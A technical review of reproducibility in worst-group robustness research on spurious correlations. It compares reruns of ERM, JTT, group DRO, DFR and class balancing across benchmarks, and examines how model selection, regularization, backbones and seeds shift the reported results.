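Some of these gaps are smaller than the spread between runs. To find out which ones are real, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used the Alexander-Govern test, which checks whether several means could all be equal when their spreads differ. The test takes an average of the means, weighted towards the more precise ones. It then measures how many standard errors each method's mean lies from this average, converts the distances to a normal scale and adds up their squares. A large sum is unlikely if all the methods have the same true mean.

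In a comparison of methods that use the same group information, there were no significant differences in performance at the 5 percent level, with two exceptions. Group DRO was better on MultiNLI, and class subsampling was worse on CivilComments.

This summary is slightly too broad. The test can show that at least one mean differs, but not which one. On CivilComments, ERM also trails JTT by 6.5 points, more than three times either method's spread. Class subsampling is also borderline on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, where repeating the test with the rounded figures in the table gives a p-value of about 0.05 for each.

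Welch's t-test compares two means without assuming equal spreads. For means $m_1$ and $m_2$ with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ over $n$ runs each,

$$t = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n + s_2^2/n}}.$$

For group subsampling against group DRO on Waterbirds, this gives

$$t = \frac{89.1 - 87.1}{\sqrt{1.1^2/5 + 3.4^2/5}} = \frac{2.0}{1.60} \approx 1.25,$$

with a p-value of about 0.27. Five runs are not enough to tell which method is better, but they don't show that the two are equal either. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 2-point advantage for group DRO to a 6-point advantage for subsampling.

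For group DRO against group reweighting on MultiNLI,

$$t = \frac{78.0 - 69.6}{\sqrt{0.7^2/5 + 1.0^2/5}} = \frac{8.4}{0.546} \approx 15.4.$$

A difference this large would arise by chance about once in a million times.

### The exception on MultiNLI

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suspect that group DRO does best on MultiNLI because the spurious correlation there is mild. Few sentence pairs contain a negation word, so a model has to learn other features. Balancing the groups removes the correlation completely, but subsampling all six to the size of the smallest leaves only 9,126 of the 206,175 training pairs. They argue that reweighting has a similar effect when training stops early, because the model has seen only some of the examples in the large groups. Group DRO changes the weights in response to the losses, so it can make a smaller correction.

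They present this as a conjecture, and lost data probably can't be the whole explanation. If a model draws $k$ examples with replacement from a group of $N$, it sees on average

$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{N}\right)^{k}\right)$$

different ones. Their best reweighted models trained for about two epochs on MultiNLI. If an epoch has as many draws as there are training pairs, that means about 69,000 draws from each group, enough to see 64 percent of the largest one. Subsampling keeps only 2 percent of that group, yet it scored just 0.7 points lower than reweighting.

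### Selection and regularization

The same study includes two ablations, experiments that remove one part of the set-up to measure its effect. In one, the researchers selected models by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. In the other, they considered only models with weak regularization, meaning the smallest penalty on large parameters and no early stopping. The table gives worst-group accuracy for each, averaged over the four benchmarks, with the change in parentheses.

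| Method | Full protocol | Selected by average accuracy | Weak regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | 57.9 (−15.6) | 64.1 (−9.4) |
| JTT | 74.1 | 54.4 (−19.7) | 64.2 (−9.9) |
| Class reweighting | 76.2 | 63.1 (−13.1) | 69.7 (−6.5) |
| Class subsampling | 69.6 | 45.2 (−24.4) | 61.1 (−8.5) |
| Group reweighting | 78.4 | 61.2 (−17.2) | 66.4 (−12.0) |
| Group subsampling | 78.8 | 68.4 (−10.4) | 77.3 (−1.5) |
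| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 (−14.9) | 70.2 (−10.3) |

For every method, removing group labels from model selection lowers worst-group accuracy more than removing regularization does. Both changes also alter the ranking. Group subsampling overtakes group DRO in each case, and JTT falls below ERM when models are selected by average accuracy. Class reweighting with group labels only in validation scores higher (76.2) than group DRO with group labels only in training (65.6), so group labels are more valuable for choosing a model than for training one.

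Theory may explain why group subsampling needs so little regularization. When a linear model can separate the training data perfectly, logistic regression without regularization converges to the boundary with the widest margin. That boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it, whatever their weights, so reweighting does not change the final boundary. Subsampling can move it because it deletes examples. The proof covers only linear models, but the results for these deep networks are consistent with it.

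Methods that used group labels in training were also less sensitive to the exact settings. Across the five best settings for each of these methods, worst-group accuracy varied by 0.4 to 2.7 points, depending on the benchmark. By contrast, it ranged from 52.6 to 68.3 percent for class reweighting on CivilComments, so that method could have ranked far lower after a slightly different search.

### SubpopBench

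Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models with their code base, SubpopBench, which covers 20 algorithms and 12 datasets, including chest X-rays and clinical notes. For each algorithm, they tried 16 random hyperparameter settings, kept the one that performed best on validation data, and retrained with three seeds.

The researchers repeated the comparison with different amounts of group information. In the hardest version, there were no group labels, so methods that need groups treated each class as a group, and the researchers selected models by worst-class accuracy. In the easiest version, group labels were available throughout, and they selected models by worst-group accuracy on the test set itself. They intended this as a best case for each algorithm, so those scores are optimistic.

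| Algorithm | Waterbirds, no group labels | Waterbirds, all group labels | MultiNLI, no group labels | MultiNLI, all group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 66.8 ± 0.5 |
| JTT | 71.2 ± 0.5 | 72.0 ± 0.3 | 65.1 ± 1.6 | 69.1 ± 0.1 |
| Group DRO | 73.1 ± 0.4 | 78.6 ± 1.0 | 64.1 ± 0.8 | 76.0 ± 0.7 |
| Balanced sampling | 70.0 ± 1.0 | 77.7 ± 1.2 | 66.8 ± 0.5 | 72.3 ± 0.8 |
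| Balanced loss weights | 71.9 ± 0.6 | 86.9 ± 0.7 | 64.2 ± 1.9 | 68.8 ± 0.4 |
| DFR | 89.0 ± 0.2 | 91.0 ± 0.3 | 63.8 ± 0.0 | 68.5 ± 0.2 |

On MultiNLI, group DRO again comes first when group labels are available, 2.7 points ahead of the runner-up. Without those labels, no algorithm beats ERM by more than 0.4 points. Yang and colleagues classify MultiNLI as a case of attribute imbalance, where one value of the attribute is rare, and find that current algorithms help little with it.

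The Waterbirds results are harder to reconcile with the earlier rerun. In SubpopBench, ERM scores 16.4 points lower than in the study by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, and group DRO 8.5 points lower, even though selection on the test set should have raised both scores. ERM's Waterbirds score also varies within SubpopBench, from 69.1 percent in the main results to 76.5 percent in a separate comparison of network architectures, with the same type of network and pretraining data.

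DFR scores 89.0 percent on Waterbirds without group labels, probably largely because of how the dataset was built. DFR refits on validation data, and the Waterbirds validation set has an even mix of backgrounds for each type of bird, so balancing the classes there also balances the groups. CelebA's validation set has no such balance, and DFR scores only 73.7 percent on CelebA without group labels, compared with 90.4 percent with them.

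SubpopBench also supports the finding about model selection. On six datasets, Yang and colleagues compared rules for when to stop training with choosing the stopping point on the test set. Relative to that choice, stopping at the highest overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 15.0 points on average, while stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy lowered it by 1.8 points. The large losses in the earlier ablation therefore come mainly from using average accuracy, and a better rule can avoid most of them without group labels.

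### A well-tuned baseline

In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) compared ERM with eight other methods on five image datasets, training more than 5,000 models. For each method, they tried 16 random settings, reran the best three with three seeds each, and reported the best of the three averages.

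Their ERM baseline reached 80.1 ± 0.7 percent on Waterbirds and 78.7 ± 2.1 on CelebA. The CelebA score is far above the 47.2 in the JTT paper but only one point below the 79.7 from Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, who settled on the same learning rate (0.0001), penalty strength (0.1) and batch size (128). This suggests that ERM's score on CelebA is reproducible when tuning is similar.

Tuning ERM for worst-group accuracy lowers average accuracy, as JTT does. On CelebA, the tuned ERM model averages 83.4 percent, while the ERM model in the JTT paper averaged 95.6 percent.

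In Joshi and colleagues' results, group balancing achieves higher worst-group accuracy than group DRO on four of five datasets, including Waterbirds (88.1 against 85.7). On CelebA, group DRO scores 89.4 and balancing 88.6, which contradicts their statement that balancing is better on every dataset.

Two of the compared methods, progressive data expansion and SPARE, share authors with the study. Progressive data expansion starts training on a small balanced set and gradually adds the rest of the data. SPARE infers groups by clustering a network's outputs early in training. SPARE came first on Waterbirds with 91.6 percent, ahead of every method that used group labels, and progressive data expansion came first on CelebA with 91.0 percent. These results may well be right, but researchers usually know best how to tune their own methods, so the study is better evidence about ERM, JTT and group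 DRO, which share no authors with it.

### Two validation examples per group

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested methods under much harsher conditions. Its five datasets include two tasks built from CelebA portraits and one of tissue images from two hospitals, but not Waterbirds or MultiNLI. Delzer and Bender cut four of the five datasets to 800 training and 200 validation images, with only eight training and two validation images in each minority group. They trained one ordinary model per dataset version, from random initial weights, then tried to correct it with five methods.

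Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the best method overall. It alters images until the model changes its prediction, then asks a teacher whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. This method had the highest average of the four group accuracies on six of the nine dataset versions, while DFR came first on one and group DRO on none.

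Bender has a direct stake in this result, as first author of the 2023 paper that introduced counterfactual knowledge distillation. The design also favors the method in three ways:

- Its teacher was a model trained on balanced data, a stand-in for a human expert. The other methods had no access to such a model.
- DFR normally uses held-out data, but here it had to refit the last layer on images the model had already trained on, usually 32 of them. The model often classified all 32 correctly before the refit, so there was almost no error left to learn from. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that this choice probably weakened DFR.
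- The other four methods relied on the tiny validation groups to choose settings and stopping points. Counterfactual knowledge distillation used the teacher's judgments instead.

Validation is very unreliable when a group has only two images. The group's accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent, so one image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points. Suppose one model has a true accuracy of 60 percent on a minority group and another has 40 percent. If each classifies two validation images independently, the better model scores higher only 48 percent of the time. They tie 35 percent of the time, and the worse model scores higher 18 percent of the time.

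The study's researchers repeated their experiments with group labels from an automatic tool instead of the true labels. On a synthetic dataset of colored squares, the tool mislabeled only about three of 1,000 images. Yet the worst-group accuracy of one method, which penalizes sensitivity to the spurious attribute, rose from 53.6 to 75.2 percent. Worse labels should not help, so most of that 21.6-point gain is probably noise. The researchers report no spread for any score.

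Its ranking is therefore weak evidence about which method is best, but its results do show that DFR and group DRO can fail when minority examples are very scarce. On a symmetric version of the blond-hair task, worst-group accuracy was 38.2 percent for the uncorrected model, 35.8 percent after DFR, and 39.4 percent after group DRO.

### Can a shared code base be unfair?

All these reruns can put a method at a disadvantage if its inventors tuned it in other code, because a general search may never try the settings they know to matter. Giving every method the same number of trials can also cover less of the search space for methods with more settings. On the image benchmarks, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues had 105 possible combinations of learning rate, penalty and batch size for ERM. JTT's two extra settings raised that to 1,890. Fifty trials could cover almost half of the combinations for ERM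 but less than 3 percent of those for JTT.

The same problem may explain group DRO's low score on Waterbirds in SubpopBench. Youbi Idrissi et al. and Joshi et al. both got their best group DRO results on Waterbirds with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a penalty strength of 1. In Youbi Idrissi et al.'s search space, one combination in 15 has both values. Fifty random draws would have about a 3 percent chance of missing every such combination, but 16 draws would have a one-in-three chance. If SubpopBench's search space was similar, its search may have missed these values by chance.

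Results on UrbanCars, an image dataset with several spurious attributes, are direct evidence that poor tuning can distort a comparison. The dataset's creators had reported low worst-group accuracy for many methods. When Joshi and colleagues retuned the methods with 16 trials each, scores improved by 23 percent on average and by as much as 37 percent.

However, a handicap cannot explain why JTT's advantage over ERM shrank. On Waterbirds, JTT nearly matched its original score in the first rerun, and its advantage disappeared because ERM improved. On CelebA, where JTT did worse in that rerun, Joshi and colleagues tested it more fairly by using the original paper's values for its two special settings. JTT scored 81.5 percent, slightly above the published 81.1, but their ERM baseline scored 78.7. JTT's advantage was therefore 2.8 points, compared with 33.9 in the original paper.

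The objection is stronger for JTT on MultiNLI, where no rerun has matched the original 72.6 percent. More generally, a low score in a shared code base means the method did badly with that amount of tuning. This is useful to someone choosing a method who can't run a larger search, but it doesn't prove that the original score was wrong.

### Which conclusions hold up

The first three reruns have Waterbirds and CelebA in common. The SubpopBench scores here are from runs with all group labels. "Group balancing" means drawing training examples equally often from every group.

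| Benchmark and method | Youbi Idrissi and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Joshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: ERM | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 80.1 ± 0.7 |
| Waterbirds: JTT | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 72.0 ± 0.3 | 83.1 ± 3.5 |
| Waterbirds: group balancing | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 77.7 ± 1.2 | 88.1 ± 0.6 |
| Waterbirds: group DRO | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 78.6 ± 1.0 | 85.7 ± 0.8 |
| Waterbirds: DFR | – | 91.0 ± 0.3 | 90.6 ± 0.4 |
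| CelebA: ERM | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 62.6 ± 1.5 | 78.7 ± 2.1 |
| CelebA: JTT | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 70.0 ± 10.2 | 81.5 ± 1.7 |
| CelebA: group balancing | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 87.4 ± 0.8 | 88.6 ± 1.0 |
| CelebA: group DRO | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 89.0 ± 0.7 | 89.4 ± 0.1 |
| CelebA: DFR | – | 90.4 ± 0.1 | 89.1 ± 1.2 |

Training with group labels beats ERM in all three studies, on both benchmarks, but the size of the benefit does not reproduce. Group DRO's gain over ERM on Waterbirds was 27.7 points in the original paper but 1.6, 9.5 and 5.6 points in the three studies, and the 1.6-point gain is within the noise. When data are very scarce, group DRO can even do worse than ERM. In one of the nine dataset versions that Delzer and Bender tested, its worst-group accuracy was 4.8 percent, compared with 7.3 percent for ERM.

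Group DRO's large advantage on MultiNLI holds in both reruns that include that benchmark, but its advantage over simple balancing is less consistent on the other benchmarks. On Waterbirds, balancing is ahead in two of the three studies and less than a point behind in the third. On CelebA, group DRO leads by 0.8 to 2.6 points.

DFR scores about 90 percent on both image benchmarks in the two studies that ran it with enough held-out data, so its results are among the most reproducible here.

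JTT does not consistently outperform ERM. On Waterbirds it beats ERM in all three studies, but by at most 3.0 points. On CelebA its results range from a loss of 4.1 points to a gain of 7.4, with very large spreads in two of the studies. On CivilComments it has a clear gain of 6.5 points in the first rerun, but in SubpopBench it gains only 0.6 points with all group labels and loses 12.2 without them.

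The most consistent finding is that model selection matters. Youbi Idrissi et al. and Yang et al. both found that choosing models by average accuracy lowers worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points on average. Joshi et al. found that the worst settings within the recommended ranges achieved at most 30 percent of the worst-group accuracy that the best settings did. Differences between the methods themselves are usually much smaller.

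## Training and tuning choices that move the result

Reruns in shared code show that set-up affects worst-group accuracy, but two reruns usually differ in many ways at once. Experiments that change one choice at a time can show which differences are large enough to explain the published gaps. Several choices shift worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points, and the same change can help one method and badly hurt another.

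### Weight penalties and early stopping

Sagawa and colleagues trained ERM and group DRO on Waterbirds with three setups. The standard setup used a penalty of 0.0001 on large parameters and ran for 300 epochs. The second raised the penalty to 1. The third kept the standard settings but stopped after one epoch. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Settings | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
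|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Strong penalty | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| One epoch | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |

Test accuracy equals training accuracy minus the generalization gap. The strong penalty reduced this gap for both methods, from 40.0 to 14.4 points for ERM and from 23.1 to 12.9 points for group DRO. But it also kept the network from fitting every training image, and the resulting errors fell on different images for the two methods.

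ERM can misclassify most of a tiny group with little effect on average accuracy. A training accuracy of 35.7 percent on the 56 images of waterbirds on land means that ERM classifies 20 correctly, and the other 36 lower average training accuracy by only 0.75 points. Group DRO has to keep accuracy high on those 56 images, even if that means errors elsewhere.

The two methods also diverged on CelebA, where both started at 41.1 percent worst-group accuracy. With a strong weight penalty, ERM fell to 37.8 and group DRO rose to 86.7. With training stopped after one epoch, ERM fell to 25.0 and group DRO rose to 88.3. On MultiNLI, stopping after 3 epochs instead of 20 barely changed ERM (65.7 to 66.0) but raised group DRO from 66.4 to 77.7. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven weight-penalty strengths there, and none helped, so a setting that is crucial for image models can fail to help text models.

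The penalty experiment changed the learning rate as well as the penalty. Strong penalties made training unstable at the usual learning rate, so the researchers cut it from 0.001 to 0.00001 on Waterbirds. The one-epoch experiment is cleaner, although its training accuracies are probably too low. Average accuracy was lower on training images than on test images, possibly because the code measured training accuracy while the model was still learning.

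Their explanation also doesn't account for the result on Waterbirds, where group DRO was 16.9 points ahead even when both methods fit the training data perfectly. In that case they should perform about equally well, as they did on CelebA and MultiNLI. How each model reached that fit may matter, or the gap may be noise, since each figure appears to come from one run.

"Early stopping" can mean two procedures. In this experiment it means stopping at a fixed epoch, which gave ERM a worst-group accuracy of 6.7 percent. Elsewhere in the same paper it means keeping the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy, and ERM reached 63.7 percent in a search that used this rule. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also selected models by worst-group accuracy, which explains why they found that regularization helps ERM, since they could discard the settings where it hurts.

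Izmailov and colleagues tested how the choice of epoch affects results by comparing the last checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, with the one with the best worst-group validation accuracy. For group DRO on Waterbirds, the last checkpoint scored about 68 percent and the best one about 91. For group reweighting, the figures were 68 and 77 on Waterbirds, and 49 and 84 on CelebA. Reporting the last checkpoint could therefore make group DRO look no better than ERM, which scored 68.8 on Waterbirds in the same study.

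### The selection score

JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 86.7 to 62.5 percent when the method is tuned for average accuracy, and such a drop is not unusual. Liu and colleagues ran the same comparison for two other methods that need no group labels in training. CVaR DRO minimizes the average loss over the hardest fraction of the training examples. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and gives more weight to the examples on which the biased model does poorly.

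| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

The metric used for tuning changes the ranking of methods as well as their scores. Learning from Failure beats CVaR DRO on both benchmarks when tuned for worst-group accuracy, but loses by 12 to 18 points when tuned for average accuracy. All three methods tuned for average accuracy also score below the paper's ERM baselines of 72.6 and 47.2, which Liu and colleagues tuned for worst-group accuracy. Mixing the two tuning metrics in one table could therefore make every method look worse than ERM.

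Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy usually led to weaker penalties and longer training. Much of the selection score's effect may therefore come from changes in regularization.

Some methods depend much more than others on the score used to choose a checkpoint. *AGRO* (Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to find error-prone groups automatically and compares it with earlier methods, including GEORGE, which finds groups by clustering a model's features. When GEORGE's checkpoint was chosen by accuracy on the groups it had inferred, it scored 54.3 percent on a known worst group in MultiNLI. Choosing the checkpoint by accuracy on that known group raised the score to 76.0 percent. ERM gained only about two points from selection on the known group, so GEORGE's deficit against ERM shrank from 21.5 points to 1.9.

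### The size of the validation set

If fewer labels simply made selection worse, JTT's scores would fall steadily as the validation set shrinks, but they do not.

| Share of validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| One fifth | 84.0 | 81.1 |
| One tenth | 86.9 | 81.1 |
| One twentieth | 76.0 | 82.2 |

The paper's caption places the drop at one twentieth on CelebA, but the table and the main text place it on Waterbirds.

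Model selection chooses from a fixed list of candidates, so the test score changes only when it chooses a different one. The three identical CelebA scores probably come from the same model. With one twentieth of the validation set, selection chose a different model, which happened to score higher on the test set.

On Waterbirds, the search covered 27 combinations of settings for up to 300 epochs each, or about 8,000 candidates. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) reports that the full validation set has only 133 waterbirds on land. A tenth of the set would contain about 13 of them, and a twentieth about 7. With 7 images, each mistake lowers the group's accuracy by about 14 points, so candidates often tie or win by luck.

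The score of 86.9 at one tenth size is therefore weak evidence that 119 labeled images are enough. Liu and colleagues report only one score for each size. Repeating the selection on many random subsets would show how often it picks a poor model, and would take little compute because the candidate models are already trained.

### The first stage of JTT

Liu and colleagues varied the training of JTT's first model from 20 to 100 epochs on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 epochs and lower on either side. A model that trains for too long fits nearly all the training data and leaves few errors for the second stage to use. One that trains too briefly probably makes mistakes in every group, so its errors are less closely tied to the spurious attribute.

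Liu and colleagues limited their final search to 40, 50 and 60 epochs, all within the good range. They chose these values during development without looking at test results, which is legitimate, but a rerun with a wider search would waste some trials on bad values.

The best number of epochs also depends on other settings. With a batch size of 64, an epoch on Waterbirds has 75 parameter updates, so 60 epochs is about 4,500 updates. With the batch size of 128 that Sagawa and colleagues used, it is about 2,300. Training for 60 epochs with a different batch size or learning rate can therefore produce a different first model that makes different errors.

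### Class balancing

LaBonte and colleagues compared three ways to balance classes that don't need group labels. *Subsetting*, their name for class subsampling, discards data. *Upsampling*, their name for class reweighting, draws from each class equally often. *Upweighting* multiplies the loss on examples from the smaller class. They ran three seeds and trained without early stopping until the models had almost completely fit the training data.

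On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy with upsampling or upweighting collapsed over long training and ended up no better than with no balancing. LaBonte and colleagues think the models overfit the rarest examples. On CelebA, for example, upsampling draws each blond image 5.7 times as often as each non-blond image, so the model trains repeatedly on the same 1,387 images of blond men.

Subsetting had the best worst-group accuracy on CelebA, 74.1 percent, but lowered it on Waterbirds. It hurt on Waterbirds because one of the small groups, landbirds on water, is in the larger class, and cutting landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of that group's 184 images. On CelebA, the small group, blond men, is in the smaller class, so subsetting keeps all of them and raises their share of the data from 0.9 to 2.9 percent. Subsetting also did worse than ERM on Waterbirds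 in the rerun by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues.

In the rerun by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, upsampling by class was the best method without group labels in training, but it collapsed for LaBonte and colleagues. The results again differ because of the stopping rule. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues could keep an early epoch, while LaBonte and colleagues trained to the end.

LaBonte and colleagues also tested a mixture that partly shrinks the larger class and then upsamples. It reached 81.1 percent on Waterbirds, compared with 79.9 for upsampling alone. Selecting the method and class ratio by worst-class accuracy gave the same choices as selecting by worst-group accuracy on all three datasets, in line with Yang and colleagues' results.

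Baselines can also include class balancing that is easy to miss. A 2023 paper, also led by LaBonte, reported that ERM's worst-group accuracy falls during training on CelebA and CivilComments, contrary to the idea behind JTT. LaBonte and colleagues traced the fall to upsampling in that paper's ERM baseline. The terminology is also confusing, since Sagawa and colleagues use "upweighting" to mean sampling equally often from each group.

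### Backbone and pretraining

The *backbone* is the pretrained network that training starts from. Using ordinary ERM on Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues got 68.8 percent worst-group accuracy with a ResNet-50 and 88.9 percent with ConvNeXt Large, a newer and bigger network. That 20-point gain is larger than the one Liu and colleagues reported for JTT.

The two networks were also pretrained on different data. ResNet-50 trained on the usual ImageNet collection, while ConvNeXt Large first trained on a larger version whose categories include many of the bird types in Waterbirds. To isolate the effect of pretraining, Izmailov and colleagues changed only the starting weights of a ResNet-50 and measured worst-group accuracy after refitting the last layer. On Waterbirds, random weights gave about 56 percent and ordinary ImageNet pretraining about 94. On CelebA, the figures were about 86 and 88.

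Pretraining strongly affects results on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-50 that had never been trained on the dataset, fitted a last layer on validation images, and reached 88.2 percent worst-group accuracy. They concluded that Waterbirds should not be the main test of whether a method learns good features.

Paranjape and colleagues used newer backbones throughout, which changed the comparison between methods. With BEiT, an image transformer, ERM scored 90.2 percent on waterbirds on land, its worst group. Group DRO scored 93.4 percent on its own worst group, an advantage of 3.2 points, compared with 18.8 in the JTT paper. On CelebA, the newer backbone did not help ERM, which scored 39.6 percent on blond men, against 86.8 for group DRO.

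Their MultiNLI results are harder to interpret. ERM scored 75.8 percent on the listed worst group with DeBERTa, a newer text model, while published ERM scores with BERT are between 66 and 70 percent. But the paper lists that group as contradictions with negation words, which are the easiest examples for BERT, at 94.5 percent accuracy in Liu and colleagues' breakdown. The label may describe the spurious correlation rather than the examples that violate it, so the size of the gain from DeBERTa is uncertain.

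The effect of model size on worst-group accuracy can depend on class balancing. LaBonte and colleagues tested models from 3.4 million to about 100 million parameters. With suitable balancing, larger models gained up to 12 points if they could fit the training data perfectly, and up to 40 if they could not. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as models grew.

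### Batch size

Batch size, the number of examples used for each parameter update, differs widely between papers, but there is little evidence about its separate effect. Sagawa and colleagues report, without giving figures, that a batch size of 32 instead of 8 slightly improved worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI and made training less noisy, especially for ERM. Paranjape and colleagues say that longer training with larger batches improves ERM, but this doesn't separate the effect of batch size from that of training length.

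Liu and colleagues used smaller batches on Waterbirds, which may be one reason for their higher ERM score, but comparing the two papers cannot settle this. At a fixed number of epochs, halving the batch size doubles the number of updates, so a fair test would have to hold the number of updates fixed. LaBonte and colleagues did this on their text benchmarks by doubling both batch size and epochs, but they did not report a comparison with the smaller batches.

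### Data for the last layer

For methods such as DFR, the source of the data used to fit the last layer can matter more than the method used to train the network. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that trains a network without group labels and then refits its last layer. One experiment in the paper kept the trained network fixed and fitted the last layer on either training or validation images, with ten seeds for each.

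| Benchmark | Fitted on training data | Fitted on validation data | Smallest training group | Smallest validation group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 73.8 ± 2.5 | 92.5 ± 0.6 | 56 | 133 |
| CelebA | 87.6 ± 1.0 | 89.4 ± 0.8 | 1,387 | 182 |

Validation data were better by 18.7 points on Waterbirds and 1.8 on CelebA. Wang and colleagues attribute the large difference on Waterbirds to the shortage of minority images in the training set. They support this with results on colored digits, where the difference shrank towards zero as the smallest training group grew.

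Scarcity cannot be the only reason, because the validation data gave a slightly better result on CelebA even though the training set has over seven times as many blond men. The other likely cause is that the network has already trained on the training images, so few errors remain to learn from. This probably also weakened DFR in Delzer and Bender's study.

A method that trains on validation data has more labeled training data than one that uses the same images only to choose settings. This helps someone who has such labels, but it makes a direct comparison with JTT or ERM unequal.

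### Why the effects do not add up

The table lists the changes in worst-group accuracy, in points, that these experiments measured. Its last column is based only on the papers discussed here.

| Choice | Size of effect | Do papers usually report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight penalty, with lower learning rate | Waterbirds: ERM −38.7, group DRO +7.7 | Yes, often in an appendix |
| One epoch instead of 300 | Waterbirds: ERM −53.3, group DRO +9.1 | Yes, but "early stopping" is ambiguous |
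| Best checkpoint instead of last | Group DRO on Waterbirds: about +23 | Usually |
| Tuning for average instead of worst group | JTT: −24.2 on Waterbirds, −40.5 on CelebA | Usually, but easily lost when others copy scores |
| Smaller validation set | JTT on Waterbirds: between +0.2 and −10.7 | Size yes, effect rarely |
| Length of JTT's first stage | Clear effect, no figures in the text | Chosen value yes, effect rarely |
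| Class balancing | Can remove the whole gain over no balancing | Not always clear in ERM baselines |
| Backbone and its pretraining data | ERM on Waterbirds: +20.1 | Yes |
| ImageNet pretraining instead of random weights | After refitting: about +38 on Waterbirds, +2 on CelebA | Yes |
| Batch size | No separate measurement | Value yes, effect rarely |
| Validation instead of training data for last layer | +18.7 on Waterbirds, +1.8 on CelebA | Yes |

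It is tempting to explain a gap between two papers by listing their differences and adding up the effects. This fails because the effect of one choice depends on the others. In Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds results, switching from ERM to group DRO under standard settings adds 16.9 points, and giving ERM a strong penalty subtracts 38.7. Adding the two effects to ERM's standard score predicts

$$60.0 + 16.9 - 38.7 = 38.2$$

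for group DRO with a strong penalty. The actual score is 84.6. There is also no single answer to how much of the total change came from the method. It is 16.9 points if the switch to group DRO comes first and 63.3 if the penalty comes first.

Later steps can also cancel the effects of earlier ones. Wang and colleagues trained four variants of their network on Waterbirds, with worst-group accuracies from 69.0 to 81.2 percent. After they refitted the last layer, the accuracies ranged only from 90.3 to 91.6 percent. Izmailov and colleagues found that, after refitting, no training method beat ERM by more than one or two points. Changes to the training method that have large effects in the table may therefore make almost no difference to the results of a paper that uses DFR.

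A wide hyperparameter search has a similar effect, since it can replace a poor default with a better setting. For example, a strong penalty harms ERM, but the harm disappears if the search also includes a weak penalty and selects by worst-group accuracy.

To explain a particular gap, such as the one between ERM scores of 72.6 and 85.5 on Waterbirds, someone would have to start from one paper's set-up and switch its choices to the other's in different combinations. Five differences make 32 combinations, and each would need several seeds to separate its effect from chance.

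## Variation between training runs and why reported spreads can be too small

Training the same model twice rarely gives exactly the same worst-group accuracy, so many papers report a standard deviation over several seeds. This measures only the effect of the random choices that differed between the runs. A very small spread may mean that the method is stable, that little varied between the runs, or that there were too few runs to reveal the variation.

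### What a seed changes

In most worst-group studies, a new seed changes some sources of variation and leaves others fixed.

| Source of variation | Does it usually change between seeds? |
|---|---|
| Order of the training examples | Yes |
| Initial weights of the new last layer | Yes |
| Random subsampling, image cropping or dropout (switching off random parts of the network) | Yes, if the method uses them |
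| Split into training, validation and test data | No, because the benchmarks have fixed splits |
| Pretrained weights | No |
| Hyperparameters | No, because most papers tune once and repeat the best settings |
| Rounding in parallel computation | It can change even when the seed does not |

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, compared how data order and initial weights affect fairness. Their main task was to predict from census data whether a person has a high income. They measured unfairness as the gap in error rates between men and women, averaged over false positives and false negatives. They trained 50 small networks varying both data order and initial weights, 50 varying only the initial weights and 50 varying only the data order. The gap varied about as much across runs when only the order changed as when both did,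 and far less when only the initial weights changed.

They also tracked the gap from epoch 100 to epoch 300. In runs with the same data order but different initial weights, the gaps rose and fell almost together, with an average correlation of 0.94. In runs with the same initial weights but different data orders, the average correlation was 0.04. On the CelebA task of predicting whether a person is smiling, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.01.

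The gap between groups seems to depend most on the last few updates. When Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 checkpoints from different runs and trained them all on the same further sequence of batches, the gaps quickly became similar. The gap therefore also changes from epoch to epoch within a run. Its distribution over 200 epochs of one run closely matched its distribution over 200 separate runs, so stopping an epoch earlier could change the gap as much as changing the seed.

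These networks had one hidden layer of 64 units, and for CelebA they worked on features from a frozen ResNet-50. The balance between the two sources could differ when the whole ResNet-50 is trained. Still, the results are a reason to check what the seed controls in a given code base, because a script that kept the data order fixed and changed only the initial weights could report far too small a spread.

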